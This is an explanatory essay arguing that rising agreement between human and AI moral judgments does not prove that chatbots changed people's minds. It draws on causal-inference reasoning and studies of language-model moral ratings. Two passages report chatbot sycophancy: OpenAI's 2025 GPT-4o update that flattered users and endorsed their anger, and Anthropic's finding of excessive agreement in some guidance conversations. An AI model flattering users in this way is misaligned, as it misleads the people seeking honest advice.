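# Why Rising Agreement Between Human and AI Moral Judgments Does Not Show That AI Changed People's Minds

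## How people and AI models come to share moral judgments

AI chatbots learn moral judgments from people, and people now ask chatbots for moral advice. Suppose that in 2024 a polling organisation asks a sample of people whether it is wrong to buy meat from factory farms, and asks a chatbot the same question many times. In that poll, 40% of the people say it is wrong, and the chatbot gives that answer 70% of the time. Two years later the figures are 60% and 75%, so the gap has halved from 30 percentage points to 15. The chatbot may have persuaded people, but these figures do not establish that. People may have changed their minds for other reasons while newer versions of the chatbot learned from them, or something else may have changed both.

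### How a model acquires moral judgments

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are first trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. This stage is called pretraining. People often blame, excuse and praise one another in that text, so a model has to learn which acts people tend to condemn to predict it well. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for this knowledge inside models using moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into five groups, including care and loyalty. All five already appeared as separate patterns in the internal activity of models that had only been pretrained. Later training strengthened or weakened some of these patterns but did not create them.

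*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) searched the training texts of OLMo-2, which anyone can inspect, for documents that matched the model's answers to moral questions. For answers in English, 96.4% of the matching documents came from pretraining and only 2.8% from the later training on examples and preferences. These figures may overstate pretraining's influence, because pretraining supplies nearly all of the text, and a small amount of later training can greatly change how a model answers.

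Preference training, in which developers adjust a model so that it gives the answers raters prefer, is the best-known example. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI applied it to GPT-3, an early language model:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
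2. Contractors ranked several model answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. From the rankings the researchers trained a second model, a reward model, which takes an answer and returns a single number: an estimate of how much the raters would like it.
3. The researchers adjusted the language model so that its answers earned higher numbers.

Raters preferred the result to the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3.

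The human judgments in this procedure came from about 40 contractors hired by OpenAI, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with one another on about 73% of examples. For most comparisons only one contractor gave a verdict, and all the contractors followed the researchers' instructions. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the method fits a model to the stated preferences of particular people, not to "human values" in general. A model can therefore move towards or away from public opinion because a company hired different raters or reworded their instructions, even if public opinion stays the same.

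Developers also write down how they want a model to behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to have. Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training. Claude writes practice conversations based on it and ranks possible answers by how well they follow it, and Anthropic can train later versions on both. Claude therefore does part of the ranking work that contractors did for OpenAI in 2022.

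OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which it first released in 2024. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that models often work on questions with no moral answer that everyone shares, and that greater intelligence alone will not settle them. Public opinion can influence training here too, since OpenAI has made many changes to the document in response to outside feedback. These changes may affect the model later, because training can lag behind the text.

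Companies keep training their models after release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. An update in April 2025 added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with other changes, helped make the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger, and it began withdrawing the update three days after release. So in the polling example, the 2024 and 2026 chatbots are probably different models with the same name, and the people who used the first may have helped shape the second.

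### How a model's judgments reach people

About half of US adults use AI chatbots, and roughly a quarter use them daily (Pew Research Center, 2026). Much of this use has little to do with morality. The most common uses are searching for information and getting help with work, and one in ten of the 5,119 adults Pew surveyed in February 2026 said they use chatbots for emotional support.

The most obvious route is direct advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations and found that in about 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives. It sorted these conversations into nine topics, including ethics. Health, career, relationships and money made up 76% of them, so ethics made up at most a quarter, or about 1.5% of all conversations. That probably understates how often moral judgments come up, because the count excluded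 general requests for opinions, such as whether eating meat is wrong, and classified each conversation by its most prominent topic. A quarrel between partners may therefore be counted under relationships even when the question was who had behaved badly.

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that people increasingly handed over beliefs, moral judgments and decisions to language models between 2023 and 2026. The rise appeared in 68,000 prompts from public collections, and the trend was similar in 140,000 prompts that 52 volunteers donated from their own histories. People were often unaware of how they were using the models, so a survey that asks how often they take moral questions to a chatbot may undercount this use.

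Writing help is a less visible route to shared moral judgments, because the writer has not asked for an opinion. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about social media's effects on society. Some had a writing assistant, set by the researchers to favour one side, that continued their sentences in grey text. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports later experiments on weightier moral issues, including the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote.

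A model's wording can also reach people who have never used a chatbot. In the main study of *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 UK adults gave their views on political propositions. An AI model turned each writer's rating, notes or draft into a paragraph, which the writer could then edit until it matched their opinion. Writers changed the paragraph only 23% of the time, and mostly by a few words. Some will have left it unchanged because it was accurate, and others perhaps to avoid the effort of editing. Anyone who reads such a paragraph is reading a model's phrasing and emphasis under a person's name. Exposure to AI, meaning contact with a model's moral views, must therefore include contact through other people and their texts.

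### Agreement, convergence and influence

Agreement is how closely human and model answers to the same moral questions match at one time, regardless of the reasons behind them. Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected verdicts and reasons from people and models on 500 moral questions, and found that models often reached the majority's verdict but gave different reasons. The models put more or less weight than people did on harm, promises or what someone deserved.

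Convergence is a rise in agreement over time, whichever side moved. The polling example shows convergence, because the gap shrank from 30 points to 15.

AI influence is the difference between people's moral judgments as they are and as they would have been without exposure to AI. For a single question in a population:

*influence = share who judge the act wrong − share who would have judged it wrong without exposure*

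In the example, the first share is 60%, but nobody observed the second, the share there would have been without AI. If it would also have been 60%, AI had no influence even though the gap halved. If it would have been 52%, AI accounts for eight of the 20 points by which opinion rose. If it would have been 65%, AI held opinion back by five points even as people and the chatbot converged. Anthropic's study of personal guidance had the same problem, because transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead. Whom they would have asked matters just as much, because the size of a chatbot's influence depends on whether the alternative was a friend, a priest, a search engine or nobody.

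Influence in this sense does not have to be intended. Using an automatic grader, Anthropic found excessive agreement with the user in 9% of guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. A man who would have apologised to his partner after talking to a frank friend might instead talk to a chatbot and come away sure that he was right. The chatbot would have influenced his judgment by leaving it unchanged, even though no one set out to persuade him.

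Calling a change "influence" also doesn't imply that it was good or bad. If a conversation with a chatbot changes whether a person approves of cruelty, that is AI influence whether the person starts or stops approving of it. Researchers can measure how far judgments moved without settling the ethical questions of which judgments are correct and whether it is good for people to reach even correct ones this way.

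### Two ways to score agreement

Researchers mostly score agreement in one of two ways. Correlation measures whether people and the model rank the questions alike, with the model finding more acceptable what people find more acceptable. It runs from −1 (opposite patterns) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same pattern). Average distance measures how far apart the answers are. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) uses a distance measure. It puts each dilemma to a model as many times as there are human verdicts on it, then takes the absolute difference between the share of people and the share of model answers that call the act acceptable.

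The two scores can come apart completely, as in this invented example:

| Is it acceptable to... | People answering yes | Model answers of yes | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| break a promise for a better offer? | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| ignore a colleague's petty theft? | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| lie to spare a friend's feelings? | 60% | 90% | 30 points |

The correlation is 1 because the model's figures rise exactly in step with people's. But the average distance is 30 points, and on the colleague's theft most people say no while most of the model's answers are yes. Figures can also be close together but negatively correlated. If people's figures were 48%, 50% and 52% and the model's were 52%, 50% and 48%, the average distance would be under three points and the correlation would be −1.

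Moral judgments from people and AI models can correlate closely and still differ in level. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Matthew Grizzard and others compared predictions from two OpenAI models with the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 situations. The correlation was high, but the ratings differed clearly in 52 of the situations, and the models tended to rate good acts as better and bad acts as worse than people did. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) varied the circumstances of moral scenarios and found that some models shifted their answers much as people did but started from a different level than people did.

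Whether there is any convergence to explain also depends on which score researchers use. If a later version of the model in the table answered yes 25 points less often on every question, the average distance would fall from 30 points to 5, while the correlation would stay at 1. A researcher who used average distance would report strong convergence, and one who used correlation would report none, even though both had the same answers.

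### Why the cause matters

Developers rely on raters both to rank the answers that train the next model and to test it afterwards. If earlier models have already shaped what these people think, or if they consult a model while they work, their approval partly reflects the models' own views and is no longer an independent check. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines where this could lead, using a mathematical model in which one AI adviser and *N* − 1 people all try to estimate an unknown quantity. The adviser gives people's beliefs a weight of λ₁, and people give the adviser's belief a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. Each person treats the adviser's view as fresh evidence, although it already incorporates their own earlier view, and so counts that view twice. When (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the double counting compounds and the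 group's estimate does not settle on the true value, however much evidence its members collect. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. This threshold does not predict what will happen to moral judgments, since the people in the mathematical model never talk to one another and many moral questions have no true value that anyone could measure. But double counting requires only a model that learns from people who have learned from it, and a developer who takes raters' rising approval as evidence of better moral judgment is assuming that this has not happened.

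## Why an agreement score leaves the cause open

At least five explanations fit the polling example about factory-farmed meat, and AI influence plays a part in only two of them.

### Five explanations of convergence

- Models follow people. Opinion changes for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, and developers train newer versions of the chatbot on newer text and newer ratings. This is reverse causation.
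- People follow models. People ask chatbots for advice, or read text that chatbots helped to write, and some of them adopt the judgments they find there.
- Both follow a common cause. A film shot secretly in a slaughterhouse changes viewers' minds, and articles about the film become part of the text from which the next model learns.
- Both directions at once. The chatbot persuades some people, and their new opinions then help to train its successor.
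- Two unrelated trends approach each other. People turn against factory farming because meat substitutes have become cheap, while the company behind the chatbot happens to hire raters who care more about animals. Neither change led to the other, and nothing lies behind both.

If the company had withdrawn its chatbot in 2024, opinion in 2026 would have been different only under the explanations in which people follow models.

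### What the gap can reveal

A short calculation shows how little a researcher can learn from the gap alone. Let *h* be the percentage of people who approve of some act, *m* the percentage of the model's answers that approve of it, and *g* = *m* − *h* the gap between them. In each period, say a year, people close a fraction *a* of the gap because of the model, and the model closes a fraction *b* of it because its developers train it on people's judgments. So *a* measures influence and *b* measures tracking. Everything else that moves people adds *u* points to *h*, and everything else that moves the model adds *v* points to *m*:

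*change in h = a × g + u*

*change in m = −b × g + v*

The new gap is the old one plus the change in *m* minus the change in *h*:

*new gap = g(1 − a − b) + v − u*

Suppose first that nothing else is going on, so that *u* and *v* are both zero. The gap then shrinks by the fraction *a* + *b* in every period. A researcher who has only the gap can work out this sum, but not how much of it is *a*. If the gap falls from 20 points to 16 and then to 12.8, the sum is 0.2, and *a* may be 0.2, 0.1 or zero. It may even be negative, in which case the model drives people away from its own view while agreement rises. For example, with *a* = −0.1 and *b* = 0.3, people who start at 50% approval move to 48%, the model drops from 70% to 64%, and the gap still falls to 16.

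Once *u* and *v* can differ from zero, the researcher loses the sum as well. Each of the five explanations can produce exactly the same gaps:

| Explanation | Values | People who approve (%) | Model answers that approve (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People follow the model | *a* = 0.2, *b* = 0 | 50, 54, 57.2 | 70, 70, 70 |
| The model follows people | *a* = 0, *b* = 0.2 | 50, 50, 50 | 70, 66, 62.8 |
| Both directions at once | *a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.1 | 50, 52, 53.6 | 70, 68, 66.4 |
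| Common cause | *a* = *b* = 0; *u* = 10, then 8; *v* = 6, then 4.8 | 50, 60, 68 | 70, 76, 80.8 |
| Unrelated trends | *a* = *b* = 0; *u* = 3, then 2; *v* = −1, then −1.2 | 50, 53, 55 | 70, 69, 67.8 |

In each period of the common-cause row, some event leads a fifth of the people who do not yet approve to do so, and changes a fifth of the model's non-approving answers to approval. A common cause narrows the gap only when it moves the side that is behind further than the side that is ahead, which happens here because a larger share of people did not yet approve. If it added four points to both sides, *v* − *u* would be zero and the gap would stay at 20.

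The rows also differ in where approval among people ends up. If the same rates continue, it ends at 70% where people follow the model, 50% where the model follows people, 60% where both move equally, and 100% under the common cause. All four end in perfect agreement. Unrelated trends may not end in agreement, because the two lines can cross and move apart again.

### Recording people and models separately

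Reporting *h* and *m* themselves shows which side moved. Where the model follows people, for instance, opinion stays at 50% while the model's figure falls, so a reader who saw both figures would not credit the model with changing minds. Published scores often lack this information. An average distance like the one in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* ignores the sign of each difference, so it doesn't even show which side was higher.

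A fall in the model's figure does not prove that the model was tracking people's views, since the company might have changed its raters for its own reasons. But developers keep versions of their models and records of their training, so they can at least investigate why the figure fell.

Nobody has a comparable record for the public. Suppose the model stays at 70% and approval among people rises from 50% to 54%. This could happen if *a* = 0.2 and *u* = 0, which makes AI influence four points, or if *a* = 0 and *u* = 4, which makes it zero. Mixtures fit as well. If *a* = 0.1 and *u* = 2, AI influence is two points. If *a* = 0.3 and *u* = −2, it is six points, which more than offsets a two-point fall that would otherwise have happened.

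A longer series would still leave the cause open. An outside push that stays at four points takes approval to 58% in the second period, whereas influence, which weakens as the gap closes, takes it only to 57.2%. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points either way, far too wide to detect a difference of 0.8 points. Even a perfect poll would only rule out a push of constant size, because a push that fades from 4 points to 3.2 also leads to 57.2%.

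### Models that stand where opinion is heading

A push can fade in just this way without any coincidence. New moral views usually have early holders. Suppose 70% of one group, perhaps students and campaigners, approve of an act when only half the public does, and this group has written most of the web text about it. A model that learned from this text might well approve 70% of the time. Meanwhile, the rest of the public slowly moves toward the group's view through argument, films and younger people replacing older ones, closing a fifth of the remaining gap in each period.

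Here *a* is zero and the outside push is 0.2 × (70 − *h*), which raises approval from 50% to 54% in the first period and to 57.2% in the second. With influence at *a* = 0.2, *h* changes by 0.2 × (*m* − *h*) each period. Because *m* is 70, the two formulas are the same, so no series of *h* and *m* could distinguish the two explanations, however long or precise.

The model learned the new answer from people who already held it, and those same people persuaded the public. Those who changed their minds may never have used a chatbot, and opinion would have taken the same path if the company had never released one. But because the model gave the new answer before the public adopted it, anyone who looked only at the dates would think the model had led opinion.

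Early views can get into a model through text on the web, and also through the people who choose raters or write documents such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These people may belong to groups that adopt some moral views early.

The choice of questions can make this worse. A model also learns from minorities whose views never spread. Someone who looks for questions on which the public later moved towards the model will miss those cases.

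### Common causes

The early holders are a common cause, and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the classic account of how to reason about such causes in *The Direction of Time* (1956). Hofer-Szabó's *The Reichenbachian Common Cause* quotes an example from the book in which both lamps in a room go out at once. Two bulbs are unlikely to burn out in the same second, so people look for a blown fuse. Reichenbach's principle was that "if an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause."

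The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives the modern form of the principle. If two events happen together more often than they would by chance, then either one causes the other or some earlier event causes both. A common cause must also "screen off" the two events from each other, which means that once someone knows whether the common cause occurred, learning about one event gives no further information about the other.

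Reichenbach's example was a travelling theatre company whose leading man and leading lady often fall ill on the same night because they eat at the same restaurants. In the encyclopedia entry's version, the food is bad on 10% of nights. Each actor falls ill with probability 80% when it is bad and 10% when it is not, so each is ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were unconnected, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights (0.17 × 0.17), but both are ill on 7.3%. On nights with bad food, both are ill 64% of the time, which is what we would expect from two unconnected illnesses (0.8 × 0.8), so the bad food accounts for the whole connection.

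A researcher could try the same with moral judgments by listing everything that might have influenced both people's and models' judgments, comparing only cases in which these things were equal, and checking whether the connection between the two sets of judgments disappears.

If the connection does disappear, the cause may still be unclear. Suppose model judgments and public opinion rise together across many moral questions, but not when the researcher compares only questions on which newspapers took the same line. The newspapers may have influenced both the models and the public. But the same pattern would appear if journalists took their views from chatbots and passed them on to readers, in which case AI would have influenced the public through the journalists' writing. It would also appear if public opinion shaped the newspapers and models then learned from them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia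 of Philosophy shows, a causal chain in either direction and a common cause all imply the same statistical relations.

Reichenbach's principle also concerns events that recur, and is little help in explaining a single occasion. If both actors are ill tonight, the probability that the food was bad is about 88%, so even someone who knows all the rates could be wrong to blame the restaurant. Convergence on a single moral question over two years is like one such night, except that nobody knows the rates.

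### Hidden similarity

Comparing like with like works only if researchers can measure what they need to hold equal. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, examined what happens when they cannot. Their subject was friends who behave alike, and they began with a question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian might answer yes for six reasons:

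1. Joey's example inspired him.
2. Joey infected him with a parasite that suppresses the fear of falling.
3. They became friends because both like jumping off bridges.
4. They met in a club for thrill-seekers, whose membership list is public.
5. They became friends over roller coasters, which both enjoy because of a taste for thrills that no one has recorded.
6. They are standing on a bridge that is falling down, and jumping is safer than staying.

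Someone who only watches Ian and Joey jump off the bridge cannot tell whether Joey influences Ian or they merely share a taste for thrills. Holding Joey back would help keep Ian on the bridge only if Joey influences him.

The main difficulty is that the taste for thrills is unrecorded. What Joey did last year is a clue to his taste for thrills. Because friends tend to be alike, it is also a clue to Ian's taste, which affects what Ian does this year. Joey's past behaviour therefore predicts Ian's later behaviour even if neither friend influences the other. Shalizi and Thomas proved that controlling for Ian's own past behaviour does not solve this problem, and neither does assuming that all the relationships are linear.

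Recording more about each person helps only if the records include everything that matters. One study matched users of an instant-messaging service on 46 characteristics before estimating how far a new online service had spread from friend to friend. A trait outside those 46 that affected both friendship and interest in the new service could still have produced part of the estimate.

The same argument applies if a chatbot takes Joey's place. People choose whether to use one, and those who are young, curious or unattached to tradition may be more likely both to use chatbots and to take up new moral views. Developers also choose whose judgments a model learns from. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because both have recently been injured, and whose weight changes for the same reason.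 An observer who did not know about the injuries might conclude that weight gain had spread from one to the other. The paper also describes a separate problem, which is that friends often share surroundings, such as the same nearby shops and the same news. Chatbot users may likewise read the same websites. The paper concludes that measuring every source of similarity is generally impossible unless researchers control how the data are collected and can afford to collect very rich data.

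The direction of a friendship does not reliably distinguish influence from a shared taste or environment. Some researchers hoped it would, because if Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas a shared taste or environment should affect both equally. A stronger connection from Joey to Ian would then seem to prove influence. Shalizi and Thomas tested this on simulated networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody. A hidden trait affected who became friends and how fast some behaviour increased, and people preferred to name friends near the middle of the range on that trait. In about 77% of 5,000 runs, the analysis still found the stronger connection in the direction that influence would predict. A sound test would have done so in about 50%.

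The early-holders case would pass a natural test for AI influence even with *a* = 0. The test checks whether a model's earlier answers predict people's later answers better than people's earlier answers predict the model's later ones.

Shalizi and Thomas describe one way a researcher might still separate influence from similarity. The researcher finds a third person who resembles Ian as much as Joey does but could not have influenced him. If that person's past predicts Ian's behaviour as well as Joey's does, similarity is enough to explain the pattern. If Joey's past predicts it better, the difference is probably due to influence. For AI, the third person could be a model that a company trained on the same text but never released. If the public moved as far towards the unreleased model's distinct answers as towards the released model's, contact with the released model would be a poor explanation.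 In a placebo test like this, the researcher repeats the analysis where no effect is possible and checks whether one appears anyway.

### Trends with nothing in common

In the cases so far, people and the model have been causally linked, if only through a shared source. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices, and the Principle of the Common Cause* (2001) that two things can rise together without any such link. The sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain have risen over the past two centuries, each for its own local reasons. Years with high water therefore tend to be years with expensive bread, and Sober took this as a counterexample to Reichenbach's principle.

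Sober's illustrative figures cover eight years, and San Pedro, in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices and the Principle of the Common Cause*, reprints them:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
| Bread price | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 |

Each quantity is above its average in half the years. If they were unconnected, like coin tosses, both would be above average in about a quarter of the years, but both are above average in half. The correlation between the two rows is 0.99. The two numbers also converge, since the difference between them falls from 18 to 11 and never widens. That difference means nothing for water and bread, which have different units. Two percentages on the same scale can converge just as accidentally, but their shrinking difference looks meaningful.

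Philosophers disagree about whether Sober refuted Reichenbach's principle. According to San Pedro, the economist Kevin Hoover replied that a pattern in a sample counts as a correlation under the principle only if the data come from a single stable probability distribution, and quantities that keep rising do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar defence but raises a problem with it: if the principle does not apply to anything that carries over from one day to the next, it may not apply to the sick actors either, since an illness often lasts more than a day. Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, found problems with the existing defences and proposed a revised principle.

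Someone studying moral opinion doesn't need to settle this dispute, because both sides accept that two rising lines are poor evidence of a causal link. Many moral attitudes move in one direction for decades, and a model's answers may drift steadily as its developer changes its training. The usual precaution is to compare year-to-year changes instead of levels. In Sober's table this lowers the correlation from 0.99 to 0.47, and with only seven changes, chance could easily produce a correlation of that size. Chatbots have been widely used for only a few years, so an annual survey gives researchers few changes to compare.

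It would be equally rash to rule out a common cause. San Pedro discusses a theorem by Hofer-Szabó and others showing that, for any finite set of correlations, one can mathematically add events that meet all of Reichenbach's conditions for a common cause. Those events may not correspond to anything real, but the theorem means that we can never rule out a hidden common cause from the correlations alone. We also need knowledge of the world, such as what sets the price of bread.

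### Why more surveys do not settle it

More data of the same kind would not show which explanation is right. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, the economist Charles Manski (2006) imagined an observer who sees a person and a mirror image move at almost the same moment. The image might cause the person to move, it might reflect the person, or both might respond to something else. The observer could watch countless people in front of mirrors and still not know which is true without some knowledge of optics and human behaviour.

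Manski called this the reflection problem, and had worked it out formally for groups such as pupils in a school. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, supposed that each person's behaviour depends on the average behaviour of the group, with weight β, and on the person's own circumstances *z*, with weight γ:

*behaviour = β × group average + γ × z*

The group average is made up of the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Suppose *z* is the school's funding, which is the same for every pupil. The average is then γ × *z* / (1 − β), so a researcher can estimate only the ratio γ / (1 − β) from the data. If test scores rise by ten points for each extra unit of funding, funding may have a direct effect of ten points and classmates no effect (γ = 10, β = 0). Or funding may have a direct effect of five points, which the pupils' influence on one another doubles (γ = 5, β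 = 0.5). The gap equation has the same problem, because a researcher can recover *a* + *b* but not *a* or *b* separately.

Manski distinguished two reasons why a study may fail to answer its question. The sample may be too small, which a larger sample fixes, or the question may remain open even with an unlimited sample. He called the second a problem of identification. Asking twice as many people about factory farming would give a better estimate of *h*, but it would not show what *h* would have been without AI.

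He also listed three sources of evidence about social influence: experiments that randomly assign people to groups, people's own accounts of why they act as they do, and records of how they act. Agreement scores are the third kind. People's own accounts would add something, but Cheng and colleagues found that people are often unaware of how they use language models, and someone who took a view from a friend's AI-written message could not report the AI's influence.

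In the 2006 lecture, Manski recommended that researchers who cannot get an exact answer start with what the data imply on their own, then add assumptions one at a time to see how far each narrows the range. In the polling example, 60% of people now say that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong. Without AI, the figure could in principle have been anything from 0% to 100%, so AI's influence lies between −40 and +60 points. If we assume that the figure would not have fallen below its 2024 level of 40% without AI, the influence is at most 20 points. If we also assume that AI did not, on balance, turn people against the view, the influence is between 0 and 20 points.

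The range is now 0 to 20 points, but most of the narrowing came from two assumptions that a critic could reject, rather than from the survey. Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. The range still includes zero, and a researcher can exclude zero only with evidence or an assumption about how opinion would have changed without AI.

### When convergence is evidence of influence

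Someone might object that rising agreement is still some evidence that chatbots are changing people's moral views, since it is one of the things we would expect to see if they were. Evidence does not have to rule out every alternative.

Sometimes it does. The standard way to judge how much is the likelihood ratio:

*likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if AI had influence ÷ probability of the evidence if AI had none*

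Multiplying the prior odds of influence by this ratio gives the updated odds. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged. According to San Pedro, Sober thought people should reason about correlations this way rather than by Reichenbach's principle.

The objection addresses only the top of the fraction, the probability of convergence if people follow models. That probability may be very high, but the bottom of the fraction covers every way convergence could have happened without AI influence, including models following people, a common cause, and unrelated trends. If convergence was equally probable without AI influence, it is no evidence of that influence. This is often a real possibility, because developers train their models on human judgments, and there is evidence that models' answers follow human opinion.

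The ratio is high when the rival explanations make the observed convergence unlikely. Suppose researchers compare people with a frozen model, a stored version that its developer no longer updates, so the model cannot have moved towards the public. Suppose also that public opinion had been stable for 20 years or moving away from the model's answer, then began moving towards it soon after many people started using the model, and that no film, court case or campaign explains the change. Convergence would then be substantial evidence of influence. If opinion had already been moving towards the model's answer for 20 years, the same convergence would be nearly worthless as evidence, because anyone could have predicted it from the earlier trend.

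The ratio also depends on how much of the evidence a researcher describes. A fall in the gap from 20 points to 16 is equally probable under *a* = 0.2 and under *b* = 0.2. Adding that people moved four points while the model stood still rules out tracking alone, but it doesn't count against an outside push of four points. To weaken that explanation, the researcher needs evidence that an outside push would not produce, such as a larger change among people who gained access to the model by chance.

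Convergence can count against some forms of influence. A chatbot that mostly tells users they are right, as Anthropic found Claude sometimes did in conversations about relationships, may keep people's opinions where they are. If that were the main way chatbots affected moral judgment, a large shift in public opinion towards the models' answers would be less likely with AI influence than without it. Researchers therefore have to specify what sort of influence they mean before they look at the data. A hypothesis that allows people to move towards the model, away from it or not at all makes none of these outcomes especially probable, so none of them can support it much.

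Even a ratio well above 1 would favour only the claim that AI had some influence. In the polling example, opinion rose by 20 points, of which a chatbot might have contributed two and a film 18. To favour a large effect over a small one, a researcher has to ask which would have made a 20-point rise more probable, given everything else that was moving opinion at the time.

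## How closely models match people, and evidence that models follow them

Convergence is weaker evidence of AI influence if it was likely to happen anyway. It would have been quite likely if models already agreed with people before anyone consulted them, or if models change to match what people think, and there is evidence of both.

### Agreement with judgments older than the model

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model could stand in for people in studies of moral judgment. The researchers took 464 short scenarios from five published papers, in which people had already rated how moral or immoral each act was. The acts ranged from being rude to a waiter to rescuing a person from an oncoming car. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, 16 other scenarios as examples, then had it rate the 464 on a scale from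 −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral). Its ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.95. In the one dataset that allowed a breakdown, the correlation was above 0.93 for both men and women and for every age group.

The five papers appeared between 2015 and 2022, and OpenAI released this version of GPT-3.5 in November 2022. The people who gave the ratings could not have consulted it, so its influence cannot explain the correlation. GPT-3.5 probably learned its judgments from text by people who shared much of the participants' moral outlook.

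If a correlation of 0.95 can arise without any AI influence, a similar correlation today is not evidence of influence. A correlation that high also has little room to rise, so it would be hard to detect any later convergence from it.

The few mismatches are more informative than the matches. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Dillion and colleagues suggested that the model did worse where moral considerations compete, such as loyalty to a team and good sportsmanship. People and the model disagreed about these acts before chatbots were widely used, so a later rise in agreement about them would need an explanation.

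### Test items in the training data

High agreement means less if GPT-3.5's training text included both the scenarios and people's average ratings, because the model could then have repeated published answers. Dillion and colleagues ran checks for this and concluded that the model had not simply memorised the scenarios.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, approached the problem differently. They took 30 of the same scenarios and changed a few words in each, sometimes only one letter, so that the text stayed almost the same but the meaning did not. In all, 374 people in the United States rated either the original or the reworded scenarios, again from −4 to 4. Four models rated both sets. These are some of the average ratings, with the original first and the reworded version second:

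| Original act | Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to shame him | "shame" became "shave" | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | "stray cats" became "rats" | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |
| Trying to find the owner of an expensive briefcase | "owner" became "key" | 3.4 → −0.5 | 3.6 → 3.7 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | "wrongfully" became "rightfully" | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |

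On the original scenarios, the models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99. On the reworded ones, the correlation fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. The rewording moved people's ratings by 2.2 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.4.

Schröder and colleagues concluded that the models responded more to similar wording than to similar meaning. This does not prove that the models had memorised these 30 scenarios, because a model that had learned from many other texts that cutting off an elder's beard is a humiliation would make the same mistake. Newer models may have less of this problem, as the four tested were small or old by today's standards. The AI company Imbue found that GPT-4 judged most of another set of reworded moral scenarios correctly, while the company's human evaluators made many errors, often because they misread the text.

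A model only had to separate good acts from bad ones to reach the near-perfect correlation on the original scenarios. People rated 14 of the 30 acts as clearly bad and 16 as clearly good, and no average rating fell between −1.96 and 2.4. A program that gave every bad act −4 and every good act 4 would also have correlated with people's averages at 0.99.

*One Model, Many Morals* offers more direct evidence about copying, because its researchers could search OLMo-2's training text. Only about 3% of the text in the model's English answers matched that training text word for word, and the overlap was nearly the same in correct and incorrect answers. If the model had been recalling the correct judgments from memory, we would expect more overlap in the correct answers. But the search would miss a verdict that the model had memorised and explained in new words.

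Leaked test items can make agreement between models and people rise over time, as well as making it high in a single test. Suppose a researcher publishes a set of dilemmas with people's answers, and a company then trains its next model on text that includes them. The new model will probably match people's answers to those dilemmas more closely than the old one did, even if public opinion has not changed and both models answer other moral questions the same way.

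### Questions that divide people

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* used harder cases, taken from a Reddit forum where users describe a personal conflict and strangers judge whether the poster was in the wrong. The final set had 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, and ten models judged the same dilemmas.

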